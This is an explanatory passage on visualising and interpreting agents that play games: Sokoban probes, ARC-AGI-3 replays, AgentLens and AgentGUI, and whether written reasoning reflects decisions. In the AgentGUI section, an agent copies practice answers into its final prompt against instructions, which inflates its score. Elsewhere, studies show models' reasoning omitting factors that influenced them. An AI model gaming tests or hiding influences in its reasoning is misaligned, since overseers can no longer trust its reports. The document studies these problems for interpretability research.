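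Editing the channels for the agent's movements changed its action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The researchers explain that the rate is still fairly low because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and they didn't exclude the cases where it was. For box movements, the rates were close, at 86.3% for the channels and 82.5% for the probe.

They also erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing it in the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. To compare equal numbers of channels, they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen path channels and still got a drop of 41.3%. The other channels evidently matter a little, and 21 of them have no label because nobody could see a pattern.

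Two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The probes in the earlier studies gave only one answer per square, the next push, so they could not show the second push until the first was over. The network keeps the later push in a separate set of long-term channels, which are active well before that push happens.

Researchers still disagree about whether any of this is search. Bush and colleagues interpret the changing arrows as the agent trying out a plan, evaluating it and picking a better one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a record of how good each plan was. They didn't find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't compare plans in this way. The 2025 paper gives a more exact account of the mechanism, in which the network's weights extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target, one square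 at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can grow. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. On the board, this looks just like an agent noticing a mistake, so watching the arrows is not a good way to settle whether the network is searching.

One test supported the account of the weights. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

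### What each view needs

| View | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy arrows | A game that can start from any position, an agent without memory, few movable objects | Opposite actions cancel out, or the number of positions explodes |
| Activation viewer | A layer that keeps the layout of the board, and an editor that moves one object at a time | No single channel follows the object |
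| Probe arrows | Labelled episodes, and a concept chosen in advance that the network stores square by square | The network uses a different concept, or one square needs two answers |

Like edited games, policy arrows work poorly for agents with memory because the hidden state may not match the agent's new square.

The main risk with probes is choosing the wrong concept to test. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of actions for the next ten steps. Their probes for this had 64 times as many weights as the ones for single squares but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. If they had tested only this idea, they could easily have concluded that the network had no plan. The result rules out only a list that a linear probe can read.

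The activation viewer has a similar weakness. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the maze work to an agent with several objects to collect, and reports no channels that specialize in one of them. Strongly negative activations mark the areas of interest, and they become much more positive as the agent collects the objects. A user who searched the channels for a bright patch on each object, as in the cheese maze, would find nothing to label. Even so, adding the same amount to a whole channel redirected the agent.

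Mini and colleagues published their maze tools, and *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* used them to study the same network. The 2024 Sokoban release includes trained models, code and videos of the probes' predictions. The videos are easier to start with, but a viewer can't move a box in them to see whether the plan changes.

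## Language models playing games: replays beside written reasoning

The maze and Sokoban researchers had the networks' weights, so they could read and edit every activation. People who study a language model playing a game often can't, because a company runs the model on its own servers and returns only text. However, that text may include a written argument for the move, which the CoinRun and Atari agents never produced.

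### What one step can contain

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small grid games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules, controls and goal by acting. One system that plays them, described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), writes code, saves notes to a memory and submits its actions in batches, each with a written prediction. A viewer can compare each prediction with the next frames, much as the Tug-of-War reviewers could check the agent's predicted states. In one game, the system ran twenty frames through its own code to check a 42-action plan it was already carrying out.

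The program that connects a model to a game, called a harness, determines what the model can remember from earlier steps. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on 25 public games in the benchmark organizers' evaluation and 85.1% in the NVIDIA harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) includes a side-by-side video of the same model playing one game in two harnesses. The model solves all six levels with the harness that retains its reasoning between turns, whereas no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first. Someone who saw only the official run could easily attribute a failure caused by the harness to the model.

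Some of what the model remembers may also be unreadable. ARC Prize, which organizes the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that carries forward notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves "opaque reasoning state" and condenses long conversations. The higher score came from the run whose memory is harder to inspect. Even the readable notes may take some decoding, because Astra developed its own shorthand for the games. DRLViz users, by contrast, could see all of the agent's memory, but it had no labels.

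### Stepping through an ARC-AGI-3 replay

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Replay* is a web page that shows a recorded game, a summary of the session and a panel called "Reasoning Log". Keyboard shortcuts play or pause the recording, move to the previous or next frame, step or marker, and jump to the start, the end or a chosen frame. Frames and steps are separate because one action can produce several frames.

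ARC Prize's *Recordings & Replays* describes the recording format. Each entry has a time, the frame, the action, the available actions, the number of levels completed and a field for reasoning. The format has no field for activations, so the viewer cannot show the model's internal state.

The reasoning is also optional. The operator running the agent can attach up to 16 kilobytes of it to an action, or about 2,700 English words at six characters each. It could be the model's full reasoning, a summary or a single phrase. In the sample recording, the "thought" attached to an upward move is "move up". A panel may be empty because the operator didn't submit any reasoning, even if the model produced some.

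Written reasoning can make a replay much easier to interpret. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays with their reasoning traces, looking for places where a model formed a hypothesis, abandoned a correct one or held on to a wrong one. It found three common kinds of failure. In one, called "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model learns what an action does nearby but still misunderstands the game. This would be hard to distinguish from aimless exploration by looking at the moves alone. The two models scored only 0.43% and 0.18%, so stronger players may fail in different ways.

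The benchmark's score does not show how much a model reasoned before each action. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, scores each level by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the player took and squaring the result. If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, it scores 25% for that level, whether it wrote ten words before each action or a thousand. A timeline with one mark per action also leaves out this difference. Adding the length of the reasoning to each mark would help viewers find the steps where the model wrote much more than usual.

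### Replays in public arenas

PlayTheAI, a site where language models compete at games such as Connect Four, has a simpler viewer. Users can step forwards or backwards one move at a time, with the full list of moves beside the board. The viewer also shows when a model made an invalid move or needed another attempt. This matters more for language models than for the agents in earlier sections, which could choose only from a fixed set of actions. If a harness prompted the model for another move without recording the error, the replay would make the model look more competent than it was.

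A list of moves can show that a model missed a forced win, but not why. PlayTheAI claims that ratings show how a model performs and replays show why, but the site's description of its replay viewer mentions no reasoning or activations that might explain such a mistake.

*Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, an article on Chess.com, reports that models in Kaggle's Game Arena can give their "reasoning" behind each move. LAION's *GAME REASONING ARENA* describes another platform that records reasoning traces automatically.

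Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* adds poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk to work out who is secretly against them. In Werewolf, a player's public statements are moves and may be lies, so a replay viewer has to keep what a model tells the other players separate from what it writes privately.

### AgentLens: summarizing a simulated town

*AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a visual tool for Reverie, a simulation in which 25 language-model agents live in the same town, each with its own plans, memories and conversations. Replay viewers for one game at a time don't help much with a simulation like this. Reverie has no score or winner, but its record resembles that of a role-playing game. One character's morning takes up 4,000 time points, and a single time point can contain hundreds of logged events.

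AgentLens draws each character as a coloured line, with time running horizontally and location vertically. Lines come together when characters interact. Double-clicking divides the lines into ten summarized segments, and zooming in divides the visible period more finely. Users can also search the characters' memories for a topic.

To make the summaries, a separate language model first writes a short description of each time point. Another model turns each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists. The program then moves two adjacent windows along the timeline and looks for places where their contents differ. For a stretch of $n$ time points with lists $e_t$, it calculates a cost:

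$$c = \sum_t k(e_t,e_t) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s,t} k(e_s,e_t)$$

Here $k$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists. The cost is zero if every description in the stretch is the same and rises as they become more varied. The program takes the cost of both windows together, subtracts the cost of each window separately, and starts a new segment where the difference peaks. Suppose "sleeping" and "writing" have a similarity of 0.2 and each window covers two time points:

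| First window | Second window | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping, sleeping | Sleeping, sleeping | 0 |
| Sleeping, sleeping | Sleeping, writing | 0.4 |
| Sleeping, sleeping | Writing, writing | 1.6 |

The peak marks the change from sleeping to writing. This method works well for lasting changes of activity, but it could miss a decision within a longer segment if the decision takes one time point and changes nothing visible. It could easily have missed the CoinRun hallucinations this way.

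Clicking a line opens a detailed timeline of what the character perceived, thought and did. For each decision, the user can read the full prompt that the simulation sent to the language model. A third view, the replay of the town, jumps to the same character and moment.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a character named Sam learns about a Valentine's Day party without talking to anyone about it. The lines show that he was in the same room as two people discussing it, and the replay confirms this. The user then opens Sam's decision not to join them and finds a statement in the prompt that he doesn't know one of the two very well. The prompt shows everything the model received for that decision, but not which part led to it.

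### Possible causes and the AgentLens user study

AgentLens also highlights earlier events that might have caused a selected one. When the simulation logs which memory it retrieved, AgentLens takes the link directly from the log. Otherwise, it compares the wording of events and flags any earlier one whose similarity to the selected event exceeds a threshold.

Similar wording is weak evidence of a cause. Two breakfasts on consecutive days could have nearly identical descriptions without either causing the other, and a memory that did cause a behaviour could be worded differently enough to fall below the threshold. A better test would be to delete the flagged memory, rerun the simulation from that point several times, and see whether the behaviour changes. Lu and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting users edit memories.

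In a user study, 14 participants used both AgentLens and a baseline with a replay and text logs, in random order. On six short tasks, AgentLens reduced the average time by 33% to 78%. More than 42% of participants failed the hardest of these, finding the cause of a behaviour, when they used the baseline. In a longer task, nine participants used AgentLens to trace how a topic spread through the town, which nearly everyone considered impossible with the baseline.

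These results are good evidence that AgentLens makes a large text record easier to search. They are weaker evidence that the summaries or the cause tracing helped. The description of the baseline mentions no topic search, so a search box alone might have produced much of the improvement. Participants rated the cause tracing 4.0 out of 5 for being expected and credible, the lowest of the eight ratings, and a rating can't establish that the suggested causes were right.

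Some discoveries didn't depend on knowing the model's reasons. One participant found a fault in the simulated town just from the record of what a character perceived, which showed that the character could observe someone in the next room, apparently through a wall.

### AgentGUI: finding facts in long records

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, tested a similar display outside games. Their tool visually separates an agent's reasoning, tool requests and results, and has other views for time spent, files and terminal output. Eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two recordings, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard. In one recording, an agent trained an image classifier, and in the other it improved a prompt for medical questions. The recordings lasted between 19 and 40 minutes.

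| | AgentGUI | Existing dashboard | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds | 0.023 |
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% | 0.031 |

The accuracy result is less certain than it looks in the table, because one participant scored only 50% with the dashboard. The other seven must have averaged about 84%, so the difference is smaller without that participant. The time result is more consistent. For questions about how the agent divided its time, the p-value was 0.008, the lowest this test can give with eight people, so all eight must have been faster with AgentGUI.

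Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, and the quiz told participants where to find it. The study therefore measured how quickly people could look up facts, not whether they could discover an unexpected problem. The recordings contained at least one such problem. In one run, the agent wrote the answers to its practice questions into the final prompt, against its instructions, and scored 100% on those questions but 42% on the test. An analyst could find the copied answers in the saved prompt without relying on the agent's reasoning.

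The time saving would probably also apply to some questions about games, such as when an agent wrote a certain note or which program it ran before a move. ARC-AGI-3 agents that write code produce the same mixture of reasoning, tool calls and results. One such agent, "The Duck", won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for open-source entries. It is a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python.

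It is much less clear that the result applies to explaining a lost game, because the user would also have to follow a changing board and find the decisive step without being told where to look. The StarCraft viewers struggled with this. A fair test would give people a complete lost game and ask them to find the first serious mistake, with the same text and board in both interfaces.

### Why written reasoning is not an attribution map

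An attribution map is calculated from the network. With integrated gradients, for example, the attributions must add up to the change in output that they explain. Written reasoning is another output of the model and has no such constraint. It can leave out a factor that affected the move or include one that didn't.

Written reasoning can very often omit factors that influenced a model. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which models used hints but mentioned them in fewer than 20% of those cases. In the Breakout experiment with planted hint pixels, by contrast, most students recognized from saliency maps that the agent relied on those pixels. The tasks and networks were too different for a direct comparison, but the study of hints shows that a factor may have influenced a model even if the model didn't mention it.

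Sometimes the record shows a mismatch between a model's written reasoning and the move it plays. In an example from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a chess model considers moving its king to f2 and making its rooks more active, but then plays b2 to b3, a move its reasoning never names.

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested how much explanations reveal about a move when they don't name it. GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in endgame puzzles. Parfenova then removed the move and other direct clues from each explanation and asked a different model to identify the move. The table shows how often two such models guessed the move on the first try, across 50 puzzles and three styles of explanation.

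| Information given | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked explanations added very little information beyond the position, and the small gains could be due to chance. The full explanations mostly conveyed the move itself. A viewer who reads such an explanation beside the move may find it convincing, even though the same words might fit several other moves.

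But the guessing models were poor at the task. Given the masked explanations, Llama returned a readable move only 44% of the time, and a strong human player might have inferred more from them. Masking can also remove legitimate reasons, such as which square a pawn needs to reach. Parfenova therefore treats the test as indirect evidence about faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what produced the decision.

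Familiar chess terms weren't a reliable sign of good play either. In rook endings, the model's move was easier to guess when the explanation mentioned an expected theme (52% success, compared with 40% when it didn't), but the move was correct less often (9% compared with 14%).

Written reasoning can still be useful, because the text a model has produced becomes part of the input for what it writes next and so can affect the action. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds that language-model agents carry out the decisions they state but fail to draw correct conclusions from their own reasoning. The stated decision may therefore be a better guide to the action than the reasoning before it.

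The same paper describes earlier experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who shortened or paraphrased a model's reasoning or added mistakes to it. An analyst could do something similar with a game. Suppose a model's notes contain the line "red tiles end the level" and the model walks around a red tile. The analyst could restore that position, delete the line and run the model 50 times. If the model now often steps on the tile, the note was influencing its route. If it still avoids the tile, it may have worked out the danger again from the frame, or the note may never have mattered.

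### Looking inside a model as it plays

Researchers with access to a model's activations can use the same methods as in Sokoban. One example is Othello-GPT, a small network that receives a list of moves in the board game Othello and predicts legal next moves. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Nanda and colleagues trained 64 linear probes on its activations, one for each square. The probes recovered the contents of every square almost perfectly, although the network had received only the moves.

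Drawing the probes' predictions as a board after each move would let viewers compare the model's internal representation with the real position. A mismatch would suggest that the model had represented a piece incorrectly, which a replay alone couldn't show. As in Sokoban, the choice of concept matters. Earlier researchers had failed to find "black", "white" and "empty" with linear probes, but Nanda and colleagues succeeded by testing whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was. Their probes show what the network represents about the board, but not why it ranks one legal move above another. Othello-GPT is also far smaller and more specialized than the models in public arenas.

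For larger models, a game viewer could use features from sparse autoencoders. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that only a few of these features are active at once, and that researchers can label a feature by finding the text that activates it most strongly. The viewer could then show which features were active as the model wrote its reasoning and chose its move.

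Such a display would need model weights that the analyst can run, which rules out many commercial models. It would also be very dense. If a model writes 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before one action and a layer has 4,096 activations per token, that layer alone produces about 8.2 million numbers, 128 times as many as the ViZDoom agent's hidden state contains over 500 steps. Even with 50 active features per token, there would be 100,000 feature activations to search through for each action.
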